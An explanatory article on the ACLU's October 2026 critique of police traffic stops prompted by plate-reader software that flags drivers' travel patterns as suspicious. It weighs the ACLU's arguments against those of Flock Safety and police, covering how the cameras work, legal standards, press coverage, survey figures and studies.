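# The ACLU's October 2026 report on police stopping drivers whose travel patterns plate-reader software calls suspicious

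## Plate readers, traffic stops and the ACLU report

Police in the United States use automated license plate readers (ALPRs), cameras with software that record which vehicles pass a given spot and when. On 26 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation that litigates and lobbies on privacy and policing, published an article by its analyst Jay Stanley about a newer use of those records. Stanley argues that police increasingly pull drivers over because software finds their travel patterns suspicious, and that officers often cite a minor traffic violation to hide this reason. Companies that sell the software say it helps find drug traffickers, human traffickers and organised thieves. The ACLU and the companies disagree about the law and about factual matters such as what the software does and how often it picks out the wrong person.

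### From a passing car to a shared database

A plate reader photographs or films passing vehicles. Software finds the plate in the image and reads its characters, and the system stores them with the date, time and location. It can also log the vehicle's type and colour, according to *Automated License Plate Readers*, a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The reader records every car in view, whether or not the driver has done anything wrong.

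Some plate readers stand on poles or highway signs, and others ride on patrol cars. Small towns often place them at every entrance and exit, so that nobody can visit without leaving a record. *Automated License Plate Readers*, by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes one such town, Tiburon, California, which had just over 9,000 people and one of the largest collections of plate data in the state at the time. A single reading reveals very little, but hundreds of readings of the same plate let police work out where a driver probably lives and works. Before plate readers existed, as EFF points out elsewhere, officers had to note plates by hand, so they had to choose which cars were worth the trouble.

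Plate readers are now ordinary police equipment, at least in big departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites a 2020 federal survey in which nearly 90% of the largest sheriffs' offices used them.

Police can follow a car on a road trip because towns pool their cameras' readings. Flock Safety, the best-known US vendor, streams readings from its customers' cameras into a private national database and opens it to police around the country, according to *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share that data across jurisdictions. An officer in one state can look up a car that a camera recorded three states away if the agency there shares its readings.

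How far back an officer can look depends on how long the system keeps plate records. In August 2026, after a year of criticism, Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to one week in some places, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Other police databases keep records much longer.

### Hot lists, history searches and pattern alerts

The oldest use of plate readers is to check for plates on a hot list, a list of plates police are already looking for. The system checks each new reading against the list and notifies an officer as soon as one matches, so a nearby patrol can learn that a stolen car has passed a reader while the car is still on the same road.

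In a history search, an officer types in one plate and sees where readers have recorded that vehicle. A detective who gets a plate number from a witness to a burglary can check where the car went that night. The search also works on plates with no connection to any crime, so officers can abuse it. Two police officers in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, resigned in August 2026 during an investigation into misuse, and Axios, citing local reporting, wrote that one of them had used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner.

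Pattern-alert software searches the recorded movements of a great many vehicles, without starting from a suspect, and notifies police of cars whose travel fits a pattern that a company or agency has defined as suspicious. Police in Westchester County, New York, were using such a tool by March 2022, when it flagged David Zayas's grey Chevrolet. Neither the car nor its speed was unusual. The journalist Thomas Brewster reported that the software had searched 1.6 billion plate records, gathered across the state over two years, and classed the car's journey as typical of a drug trafficker. A prosecutor's filing listed nine trips from Massachusetts to different parts of New York in under a year, along routes that traffickers were known to use. The US Border Patrol runs a similar national program. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025),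 an Associated Press account, describes an algorithm that flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took.

An officer who gets a hot-list match can check for a mistake by reading the plate again to see whether it is the stolen car's. Rereading the plate doesn't help with a pattern alert, because the car did make the trips and the uncertainty is about why. A man who drives upstate every month to see his mother can leave the same plate readings as one who makes the trip with heroin in the trunk.

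During a traffic stop, it can be hard to tell whether a pattern alert or a history search led to it. An officer can look up a car's past movements and find them odd without a software alert, and the driver would probably hear the same explanation either way.

### How large Flock's network is

Newsweek's story on the ACLU article, *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026), cites the ACLU for a figure of around 120,000 Flock cameras. The figure comes from Flock, which told Axios in August 2026 that it had over 120,000 cameras. The ACLU used the same figure that month in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. According to the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty, Flock also told the Washington Post that it operates in more than 6,000 communities and makes roughly 20 billion scans a month. That works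 out at about 5,500 scans per camera per day.

Flock does not publish a list of its cameras, so outsiders have checked the total against public maps where volunteers log the cameras they see. The maps give somewhat lower counts, as expected, since volunteers have not covered every street. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* put the mapped total at around 110,000 in August 2026. A month later, Sherman (2026), in *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways*, gave 104,883.

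The best check on Flock's stated camera count comes from DeFlock The USA, a site that wants the cameras gone. In December 2025, a security researcher, Joshua Michael, downloaded Flock's own device records through what he described as an access token that needed no login, and he later published the data. Some retellings concluded that the network was about twice the size Flock admitted. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) found that the higher figure, 183,858, included cameras that Flock had only planned or had already taken down, and that 123,638 were in service. The site's volunteers had separately mapped 115,062 of Flock's cameras, or about 93% of the number in service. The site had reason to prefer the bigger number, so its endorsement of the smaller one is fairly convincing. The records predate Flock's public statement by more than half a year, so the two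 counts match only approximately.

The campaigners were still using the figure of 120,000 in early December, in DeFlock The USA's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026), which discusses a reported cut in Flock's workforce. That is a sound round number for Flock's plate readers in the second half of 2026, but it is too low for all plate readers because Flock has competitors such as Axon. The volunteers' map showed 142,848 active cameras of all brands in September.

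### Traffic stops and the grounds for them

In a traffic stop, an officer orders a driver to pull over, and the driver may not leave until the officer allows it. By the ACLU's count, US police stop more than 20 million people a year for alleged traffic violations, or more than 50,000 on a typical day. State and local traffic codes give police hundreds of possible reasons to stop a car, so an officer who follows one for a few miles can often find a reason.

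Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and investigate a crime. This means specific grounds that the officer can explain, not just a hunch. For example, if a dented blue van speeds away from a burgled shop and an officer sees a blue van with a matching dent two streets away, the officer would ordinarily have reasonable suspicion. Police need stronger grounds, called probable cause, to make an arrest, get a warrant or search a vehicle without the driver's consent. Seeing the shop's stock through the van's window would probably give the officer probable cause.

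An officer who sees a driver break a traffic rule may stop the car without suspecting any other crime, whatever the officer's motive. In a pretext stop, the officer cites a minor violation, real or invented, in order to investigate something else. Once the car has pulled over, the officer can ask where the driver has been, request permission to search, or call for a drug dog.

Pretext stops are much older than plate readers, but officers who once chose cars mostly on hunches now increasingly rely on software that analyses driving patterns, according to Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025), which draws on the Associated Press's reporting. Sometimes another agency picks the car. In a whisper stop, also called an intel stop, that agency gives local police an undisclosed tip about a vehicle, and they find a traffic reason to pull it over.

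This arrangement makes such stops hard to count. If the paperwork lists only a drift over the lane line, the driver and the court may never learn that there was an alert or a tip. The public tends to learn of these cases only when an officer talks, a driver sues or a reporter obtains records.

### What the ACLU published, and how the press reported it

*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) appeared on Free Future, the ACLU's blog on emerging technology, which Stanley edits. It is a short article that argues from individual cases rather than a survey of stops, though many news outlets called it a report. It opens with an interview with Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia who had not told her story publicly before. An officer who said he was with the FBI stopped her during a road trip in September 2025 and told her that her travel patterns looked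 suspicious. Stanley then discusses cases that others had made public, including some from investigations by the Associated Press and The Markup and one from a lawsuit that the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, had just won in Texas.

The word "increasingly" in the title is therefore based on such stories since 2025 and on what Flock advertises. This is reasonable evidence that the practice exists in several places, but weak evidence of how fast it is growing, because reporters and lawyers were also looking harder for it over the same period.

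Stanley's article appeared during a wider dispute over the cameras. In *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for ‘Suspicious’ Behavior*, a Gizmodo story of 27 October, Gil (2026) cited an August YouGov poll in which 46% of respondents opposed police use of plate readers in their communities and 38% supported it. Gil called Stanley's piece a blog post, which is more accurate than "report", and mostly kept to its contents. But Gil wrote that the officer told Knowles he was on a project about human and drug trafficking, whereas Knowles had told Stanley she did not know whether he had said he was contracted for such a project.

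Newsweek's story appeared the same day, with a note that its staff had used an AI assistant to produce it. Its opening is more cautious than Stanley's title. Greenwood wrote that police are "increasingly able" to flag motorists this way, which leaves open how often they do it. The headline dropped that caution and described police as flagging drivers "who haven't broken law", although an alert cannot establish whether a driver has broken the law.

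Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*, also from 27 October, led with a warning that such systems will catch more innocent people than wrongdoers. Individual stories cannot settle that claim, because it is about proportions. The opening sentence also reversed Stanley's account by describing an "AI-derived pretext" for stops. In the cases Stanley describes, the traffic violation is the pretext, and the software's output is the officers' undisclosed reason for the stop.

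TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over*, published a day later, went furthest beyond the article. It said the ACLU had outlined a pattern of stops "based solely on data from Flock cameras and other license plate readers". Stanley did write that police stop people because of where they have driven. But in some of these cases a federal agency had identified the driver or vehicle to local police, and outsiders don't know what else that agency had on file. The cases support the narrower claim that travel data helped draw police attention to these drivers.

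TechSpot wrote that the agent pulled Knowles over simply because she came from another state and her travels seemed unusual, though by her own account he mentioned only her travels. It added that he had likely used a database from Flock or another company with readers in thousands of communities. Stanley did not name the software, but suggested that the stop might have been part of the Border Patrol's program. TechSpot also asked whether driving patterns amount to probable cause, but for a brief investigative stop, police would have to show only that the pattern gave them reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard.

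## The ACLU's case against stops based on travel patterns

Stanley first made the core argument on 23 July 2025, fifteen months before the October article, when he had no traffic stops to cite. He based it on a Flock press release from that February announcing a set of tools for police. One of them, Multi-State Insights, would alert police "when suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". Stanley wrote that he had seen nobody else focus on the feature, and that it changed what police could use the cameras for.

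Across his articles of 2025 and 2026, he argues that police used to look up where a suspect's car had been, but software now searches everyone's movements to pick out suspects. It can flag anyone who makes an unusual trip, and police can hide its role by using a pretext stop. He adds that the same tools can flag people merely because their cars were near a suspect's, and that links to other databases connect a plate to a person's name and history. Someone with the right records could check the factual claims, but records can't settle what police ought to be allowed to do.

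### Investigating suspicion and generating it

*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, October 2026) described a leap from using plate data to investigate suspicious vehicles to using it to generate suspicion "where none previously existed". A detective who looks up a plate that a witness saw outside a burgled house already has a crime to investigate and a reason to look at that car. With a pattern alert, the only reason is the car's travel record.

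Stanley accepts that an officer may react to something suspicious in public. He calls the software "an entirely different matter" but doesn't explain the difference at length. The best explanation is probably that an officer can notice something as it happens, while software can find an odd route only among trips that cameras have already recorded. Police therefore have to keep records on every driver to find the few they want. Stanley objects that the government shouldn't watch people all the time "just in case we do something wrong". This objection is about values, so it would stand even if the watching caught a lot of criminals.

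The Identity Project, which campaigns against making travellers identify themselves, repeated the point within three weeks on its website, Papers, Please! (2025), and credited Stanley. It added that police can use suspicion produced this way to justify more surveillance, a search or detention, so one weak inference can lead to several intrusions. It also called the tools "pre-crime" policing, which isn't quite right, because a drug courier on the highway is already committing a crime, even if the police don't have evidence of it yet.

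The press release doesn't settle whether Flock's software works as Stanley says. "Suspect vehicles" could mean cars that the software picked out, or cars that police were already looking for and that have now crossed a state line. In July 2025 Stanley wrote that Flock was "apparently" analysing driving patterns. A month later Stanley (2025), in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, dropped the "apparently" and described a service that scans the movements of every vehicle in Flock's dataset, though he offered no new evidence about it.

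The stronger evidence concerns Flock's next AI system, which some police already use. By October 2026 the magazine Wired had obtained detailed files on it. Stanley says the system can run wide-ranging, open-ended queries of plate data, and Gil quotes Wired's statement that it can identify drivers "by their patterns of movement alone". An officer could presumably search it for cars that make a certain kind of trip, without having a particular car in mind.

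At least one New York county had made this shift by 2022, before Flock did, though Stanley dates it to 2025. *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes the case in Westchester County, where police searched the travel of everyone who passed their cameras and identified David Zayas. According to Schneier, Zayas's lawyer, Ben Gold, learned through a public-records request that the county's 480 cameras were scanning more than 16 million plates a week. Over two years that comes to about 1.7 billion readings, which is consistent with the 1.6 billion that Brewster reported. Flock could add a national database and thousands of police departments as customers.

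### Who can come up in an alert

The October article warns that "Anybody is susceptible to being stopped, searched, or worse". The people it describes seem ordinary. One moves furniture, another sells oilfield supplies, and a third is a grandmother who likes casinos. Gaps in the plate-reader records can also count against a driver. Knowles told Stanley that the officer had thought she was lying about New Orleans because his system showed no readings of her car there.

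Outsiders can't check how likely this is to happen to a given innocent driver. In July 2025 Stanley complained that Flock, as a private company, is not subject to open-records laws, so the public doesn't know what logic its algorithms follow, what data Flock trained them on or how often they are wrong. This is true of the software, but the police departments that buy it do have to answer records requests, as Gold's success in Westchester shows. A researcher could in principle ask a department for records of its alerts and of what officers found at each resulting stop.

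In 2025, Stanley also asked whether anyone knows of travel patterns typical of criminals that won't catch "vastly larger numbers of innocent people". By October 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting this question as a warning from the ACLU. The closest ACLU figure is in Greenwood's story, which says that less than 1% of the vehicles plate readers scan have any link to crime or wrongdoing. That figure covers all scanned vehicles, so working out how many flagged drivers are innocent would also require knowing how selective the alerts are.

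Stanley argues that if a company trained its software on past criminal records, the software could flag people from low-income neighbourhoods and communities of colour more often, because those records already over-represent them. He calls this "very easy to imagine", but whether it happens depends on training data that nobody outside the company has seen. A program that only checked for a fixed list of routes would instead flag people who live along those routes.

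The stop itself can also go much worse for some people than it did for Knowles, who satisfied the officer with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Stanley wrote, in a passage that Gil quotes, that such encounters will be "far more fraught, frightening and dangerous" for many others.

### Why the hidden reason matters

Pretext stops are central to the ACLU's October 2026 report, though neither of Stanley's 2025 articles on Flock's new tools mentions them. This addition lets the argument explain how a bad alert can go uncorrected.

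In a whisper stop, police can keep the original reason for the stop out of the case. The local officer acts on another agency's tip but doesn't use it to justify the stop, according to *Shhhh! Whisper Stops and U.S. v. Bowman*, a post on the University of North Carolina School of Government's criminal-law blog. The officer then tries to find new grounds for a drug investigation, again without relying on the tip. Lawyers also call these "walled-off" stops because the official justification is separate from the tip.

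If the tip came from a pattern alert, a judge may never have to decide whether the pattern justified the stop. A driver who doesn't know about the alert can't challenge it, and one released after twenty minutes probably won't go to court. Two of Stanley's colleagues, Dindial and Berkowitz (2025), wrote in *Why Police Traffic Stops Are Dangerous and Ineffective* that courts have "dramatically weakened" people's protection against unjustified stops when they are in cars.

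Stanley says the violation in a pretext stop is "often invented". Dashcam footage and an officer's admission established that it was invented in the Texas case, but a handful of cases can't show how often this happens. An invented violation makes a stop unlawful under the rules courts already apply, but where the violation is real, the ACLU is objecting to the rules themselves.

### Associations and outside databases

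Flock also advertises a tool, called Linked Vehicles or Convoy Search, that lets police "uncover vehicles frequently seen together". Stanley wrote in July 2025 that the tool put the company in the business of tracking people's associations. Two cars that pass the same cameras a few seconds apart every Tuesday might belong to a courier and a lookout, or equally to two nurses on the same shift or members of a church or political group. The plate readings could look the same in each case.

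Stanley treated this tool, Multi-State Insights and a search for cars seen in several places as variants of one thing, the use of cameras to generate suspicion. That seems too hasty. A detective who already suspects one car can use a convoy search to find its companion, which is investigation in Stanley's own sense. A search for cars seen in several places is harder to classify. Police with three burglaries and no suspect could ask which vehicles passed near all three houses, so they would be investigating a crime without suspecting anyone in particular. Search logs might show how police mostly use the tools, since Flock's logs include a field where officers enter the purpose of a search.

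The last part of the argument concerns police linking plates to other data. In August 2025 Stanley reported that Flock planned to connect its system to data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information, and was telling police they could "jump from LPR to person" (LPR means license plate reader). Flock had long claimed that its readers did not collect personally identifiable information. Plates were never very anonymous, but that claim is hard to defend when one click links a plate to a name and address. By October 2026, according to Stanley's account of the Wired files, the new system could also query arrest records, case files and brokers' databases.

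Stanley calls police purchases of such data an end run around the law. Congress passed the Privacy Act in the 1970s to restrict government files on people after some agencies had built them on people with no suspected link to crime, and buying the same files from a broker avoids that restriction. This argument is stronger for federal agencies, which the Act covers, than for town police departments, which it mostly doesn't. A bill to stop the purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate.

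### What the October article added

In July 2025 the ACLU warned about what the software might do, and by October 2026 it was describing drivers whom police had stopped. Stanley wrote in 2025 that police "could target you" because of an algorithm, and in 2026 that it had become clear the approach was spreading.

The new cases support part of this by showing that officers treat travel as suspicious and act on it. They are weaker evidence about the Flock feature that started the argument, because Knowles, the furniture mover, the oilfield salesman and the grandmother all dealt with federal officers or with local police acting on a federal agency's information. If the Border Patrol's program led to Knowles's stop, a town might not have prevented it by cancelling its Flock contract, although that would have removed one possible source of plate readings.

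### If the alerts were accurate

Stanley would still object even if a company proved that nine out of ten drivers its software flagged were carrying drugs. Such proof would greatly reduce the worry about innocent drivers, and also the worry about hidden reasons, because police would have less to hide. But in July 2025 he demanded that police not collect and store records of people's movements, and separately that they not run such records through algorithms to find suspects. Accuracy doesn't answer the first demand, and for him it probably doesn't answer the second.

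Many readers will share only the factual half of the ACLU's case, the objection that pattern alerts mostly lead police to stop innocent people. Someone can hold that objection and still be comfortable with cameras that look for stolen cars and with detectives who search old readings after a murder. That person should drop the objection if the alerts turn out to be precise, and has no reason to want the cameras removed in the meantime. The ACLU does want them removed, at least in towns it can persuade to do without them.

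### What the ACLU asks for

In July 2025, Stanley concluded that communities should refuse to let their police take part in Flock's system. His main reason for preferring refusal to rules about use is that the uses keep growing. In August he listed examples. Search logs obtained by the news site 404 Media showed that local officers ran many searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. A Texas officer searched nationwide for a woman who had self-administered an abortion. Flock had also launched a network that lets private companies put vehicles on shared hot lists. One company's record can't prove Stanley's claim that mass surveillance "always expands", but Flock's record gives a town council fair reason to doubt that today's limits will hold.

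That same article ends with a different request, for state and local laws with strong privacy protections. In another article on Flock, Stanley welcomed the growing opposition to the cameras and also called for legislation. Hidalgo (2026), a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, argued in *Time to break up with license plate readers* that California's privacy laws can limit the harm, but that communities have to give up the technology to eliminate the threat.

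The ACLU is sceptical of milder fixes. In the title of an October 2025 article in its series on the cameras, it calls police audit logs, which record who searched for what, "Not an Effective Check and Balance". *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, an August 2026 title on the ACLU's *Jay Stanley* page, suggests that changing vendors would not satisfy Stanley either.

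The organisation also works within existing laws. Its Southern California branch and EFF won a ruling from the state's Supreme Court that police can't keep indiscriminately collected plate data secret. The ACLU says it also wrote to more than 70 California law-enforcement agencies demanding that they stop illegally sharing plate data with states that have criminalised abortion care, and that the state's attorney general then told police to stop sharing the data with other states. These results are partial, but they apply even in towns that don't intend to remove their cameras.

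### Allies with other reasons

Some of the ACLU's allies on this issue are well to its right politically. Reason, a libertarian magazine, focuses on pretext stops and treats the software as a new way for police to choose whom to pull over. Someone could object to such stops without having a view on whether a town should own plate readers.

The conservative case is broader. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares the plate readers of Marco Island, Florida, to a federal database of stock-market trades. Brokers must report detailed information about all US trades to that database, and regulators can consult it indefinitely. The piece objects that both systems "sweep up sensitive data on millions of innocent people" when the government should be investigating individuals based on evidence. This objection is very close to Stanley's distinction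 between investigating and generating suspicion, but it doesn't depend on policing. Conservatives who share it might still reject some of the ACLU's other arguments. Stanley's August 2025 article, for example, attacks Flock for helping with the Trump administration's deportations, which many conservatives support.

The allies also differ over which agencies to restrict. In November 2025 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the head of US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. He urged the agency to "immediately cease" using plate readers and predictive algorithms to monitor individual Americans' movements. The Institute for Justice applauded the letter in *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025). The agency was behind several of the stops Stanley describes, but Markey's demand would still let a town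 police department buy the same kind of alert from Flock.

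## The case police and vendors make for travel-pattern alerts

Police and vendors who defend pattern alerts argue that some criminals can be detected only by how they travel, and that no single department sees enough of a journey to notice the pattern. They also argue that anyone may read a plate on a public road, that an officer still has to assess each alert, and that the software does more systematically what experienced highway officers have always done. They also cite the drugs, cash and victims that police have found.

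Nobody seems to have combined these points in a reply to Stanley's October article. By early December 2026, neither Flock nor any police organisation appeared to have published a direct response. Gil wrote that Flock did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Greenwood reported that Newsweek had also contacted the company, but the story included no reply from it.

Flock's chief executive declined to testify at a Senate hearing about the company on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026) lists no vendor among the witnesses and only one police official, Sheriff Ross Teeple of Pinal County, Arizona. The case for alerts therefore has to come from Flock's advertising, official statements and what officers have told reporters or courts.

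### Crimes that cross state lines

Flock Safety argues in *The Future of Investigations* (2025), the February announcement that Stanley first criticised, that alerting police to cars seen in several states helps investigators uncover the networks behind human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised retail crime. These crimes often involve travel between states. A crew that robs one shop in each of three states leaves each local department with a single theft and an unfamiliar car. An officer who can see all three sets of plate readings may find the same car near every shop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also cites a retail theft ring's movement between states as an example of what shared data can reveal.

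At an anti-trafficking event, Flock Safety argued that organised retail crime often funds trafficking networks, so catching the thieves could also cut off the traffickers' money. In its marketing to anti-trafficking investigators, Flock says its data platform can find vehicles or places repeatedly linked to suspicious activity, including pickup points that may indicate where victims are being exploited.

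The shop robberies are a better argument for sharing plate readings than for pattern alerts, because police can start from the three reported crimes. Alerts make more sense for crimes that nobody reports. The buyer and seller of a drug shipment both want secrecy, and a trafficking victim may be too frightened to call the police, so officers may have little evidence except a car's movements. But truck drivers, sales representatives and divorced parents also cross state lines repeatedly, so the alert has to detect something more distinctive than repeated crossings.

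Some police officials acknowledge that sharing has a drawback. Atstupenas, a member of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, told ASIS International that data in a wide network is "governed by the weakest policy in it". A town can set strict rules for its own officers and still have little control over how an officer three states away uses its readings.

### Plates on public roads

A license plate exists so that other people can identify the car. An officer may stand at a junction and write down every passing plate, and defenders of plate readers see the cameras as a faster way of doing the same thing. For many years judges mostly agreed. Smalley (2026) reported in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that they consistently held that police need no warrant to scan plates and compile the locations, because people on public roads have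 no reasonable right to privacy.

Flock still relies on those rulings. On 1 October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled that a deputy had violated a driver's rights by searching Flock's records of her travels without a warrant. A company spokesperson said the decision "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority in similar cases across the country", and the large majority of earlier decisions had in fact gone the other way.

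Hill answered that mobile phones also move around in plain view, yet the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of phone location histories. The deputy had found 50 sightings of one car, in several states, within about a month, which no officer at a junction could have collected. The public-road argument is also only about whether police may gather and search plate readings, and does not establish that a visible route is a good reason to stop someone.

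### An alert as a lead

The Border Patrol's algorithm flags an unusual "pattern of life" for a person to inspect, according to PBS, and that person can decide the trip looks harmless. If officers discarded most alerts at this point, a crude algorithm might do fairly little damage. Detectives routinely treat anonymous tips this way, and many tips are worthless.

Customs and Border Protection says that plate readers help it "disrupt criminal networks" and that it uses them under a strict policy framework, federal law and the Constitution. Citing national security, it does not describe specific operations, so outsiders have to trust that agents screen the alerts carefully.

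An officer also probably couldn't check most pattern alerts without stopping the car. A detective with a tip about a burglar can look at shop footage or call a witness before the suspect knows. An officer following a car with an odd travel history mostly sees someone driving normally. In Grace Knowles's case, the officer assessed the lead by pulling her over and asking her to prove where she had been. He let her go, but she had already been stopped and questioned because of a mistake.

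Officers sometimes skip even an easy check. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny*, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation's reply to a defence of Flock, mentions a driver whom police held at gunpoint because a plate reader had misread her plate. Comparing the plate with the alert should have caught that error. Since August 2026 Flock has required officers to attach case numbers to their searches, according to Common Dreams, but an alert can arrive before there is any case.

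### Software and the experienced officer's hunch

A former Border Patrol official told the Associated Press that the program was a more high-tech version of what agents used to do in the field. Agents learned from experience which vehicles and routes smugglers favoured, then used pretext stops to question the drivers. Anyone who accepts that practice needs a reason to reject software that does the same thing.

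Software might also be fairer than a deputy's instinct. A program that looks only at places and times can't react to a driver's skin colour or an expensive car, and its rule stays the same throughout a long shift. An auditor could run that rule on old records to see whom it flags, which nobody can do with instinct.

Flock makes a related argument that its plate readers reduce unnecessary stops. In a blog post quoted in van Pelt's *Flock's Best Argument*, the company recalled officers who had only a description such as "a white Ford" and stopped every matching car in the area, often with innocent people inside. Van Pelt, a critic of the company, summed this up in his subtitle as a claim that police can't stop being racist without Flock. The company has a point when police are looking for one particular car, because a full plate number rules out all the other white Fords. Pattern alerts, however,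 give police additional cars to stop.

The fairness argument also depends on the rule being sensible and on someone outside the agency having examined it. The Associated Press could not determine how the Border Patrol's algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. One officer's bad hunch does limited harm because the officer can follow only one car at a time, but software built on that hunch applies it to every car on the network.

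Officers can also bring their prejudices to the software. EFF examined logs of searches on Flock's network between June 2024 and October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches using language that perpetuated stereotypes about Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, searched for one slur six times while using Flock's convoy search. The searches aren't evidence that automatic alerts are biased, because officers typed them themselves, but they undercut the idea that the software removes officers' prejudice from the process. However, EFF could find the searches only because the system had logged them, and a prejudiced hunch at the roadside usually leaves no record.

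### Drugs, cash and victims

Police have found serious criminals with plate readers, but neither of the two successes described here came from a pattern alert. Fortune (2026) describes how officers already looking for a shooting suspect used Flock to track his car and traced him to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week. In the Oklahoma case, a deputy noticed a car on the road and looked up its history himself. TechSpot reported that the search of the car turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

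The new alerts also did not solve the cases Flock cited in its February 2025 announcement. The company credited its network with assisting in a 100% homicide solve rate in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and in Cobb County, Georgia, and with helping to break up a human trafficking ring in Detroit. Customers would not get Multi-State Insights, the feature Flock introduced in the same announcement, until 1 March.

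The best evidence for pattern alerts themselves is one former Border Patrol agent's account. He worked on pattern detection in California and told the Associated Press that the program had an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector said he knew of no successful interdictions based solely on plate patterns. Both men could be right if agents usually had other information about the cars they stopped, but then the patterns would account for only part of the program's success.

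A remark by Joel Babb, a Texas deputy, suggests a much lower rate. He searched a car at the Border Patrol's request in 2022, found nothing, and said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Lawyers for the driver, Alek Schott, took this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing suspicious. The remark was offhand and may have covered all kinds of stops. The 85% figure was also one man's recollection, and neither came with a published count of stops and results.

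Cash is an even less reliable sign of success than drugs. The officer who stopped Knowles told her about people his team had caught carrying large sums. Police in Kingsville, Texas, could have cited their arrest of the furniture mover, who had thousands of dollars in his truck, as the same kind of success. His employer said the money came from customers used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money, but the employer estimated that he had spent $20,000 on legal fees.

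The Justice Department has supported plate readers only in general terms. In a 2024 report on AI in criminal justice, quoted by Greenwood, the department called plate recognition "an increasingly common practice" for identifying vehicles that may be involved in crime. According to Greenwood, the department also said that new policing technology can speed up responses and strengthen evidence, but warned that using it without appropriate restraints can harm public trust. These comments could apply equally to hot lists and pattern alerts.

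### Flock's figures

Greenwood's story repeats Flock's claims that its technology supported more than 1 million investigations and incidents in 2025 and that over 40% of surveyed customers said it was involved in at least half of their stolen-vehicle recoveries. Both figures come from a survey of Flock's own police customers, described in Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). Nearly 700 agencies in 43 states took part. Those that formally tracked Flock's contribution gave counts, and the others estimated percentages.

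The stolen-vehicle figure comes from 330 agencies, of which 42%, or about 139, said Flock had been involved in half or more of their recoveries. Flock used another 307 answers to estimate that its technology assisted in 20% of the cases police solved in its customers' areas. It weighted those answers by each agency's crime and clearance numbers, so big cities counted for more than villages, and then extended the result to all its customers. Flock also checked that the agencies resembled its customer base in population size, but that check can't show whether departments that liked the product were more likely to answer.

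Flock estimated the figure of 1 million investigations by applying its survey results to FBI crime data, then adding other kinds of help, such as leads in unsolved cases and assistance to neighbouring departments. The total includes drones and other products as well as plate readers. Flock calls it a directional estimate, not an audited total, but Newsweek left out that qualification.

Flock Safety's *Shape a safer future, together* (2025), a slide presentation for Houston, credits Flock with solving more than 2,800 crimes a day, or just over 1 million a year. The 2026 survey gives roughly the same total, but for cases that Flock "supported", whether or not police solved them.

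The slides also said that police solved 15% of reported US crime using Flock, but judging by the survey, that figure was probably several times too high. Flock estimates that its customers' areas have a little over 40% of the country's crime, and that it helps with 20% of the cases solved there. If police elsewhere solve crimes at a similar rate, that comes to about 8% of solved crimes nationwide. Flock's share of all reported crime would be less than half of that because, as the company points out, most reported crimes go unsolved.

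Flock also estimates that it helped police find about 10,000 missing people in 2025, with a plausible range of 8,000 to 19,600. Even 8,000 would be a substantial benefit. But police searching for a missing person usually know who it is, and often which car to look for, so these cases too support hot lists and history searches more than pattern alerts.

Individual cities publish simpler counts. *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, published by the North Carolina city, credits the cameras with helping to recover 154 stolen vehicles, clear 244 criminal cases and find seven missing people between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, for about $75,000 a year. Nobody knows how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras, and the city notes that some or all of its answers about them came from Flock.

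Marlow, the ACLU's witness at the September hearing, argued in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026) that plate readers had spread because venture capitalists saw a chance of windfall profits, not because they cared about public safety. That is a good reason to want outside evaluations, but plate readers could still work even if investors backed them for profit.

### Independent studies

The widest outside evaluation is a 2026 working paper by criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. According to *Independent Study* (2026), Flock Safety's summary of the paper, they used FBI crime data from 216 agencies that had switched on fixed plate readers at different times. The staggered dates help separate the cameras' effect from national trends, such as the general fall in car theft. Thefts dropped by about 11% in the first year, mainly in places where the problem had been worst. Flock supplied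 the deployment data but did not pay for the research.

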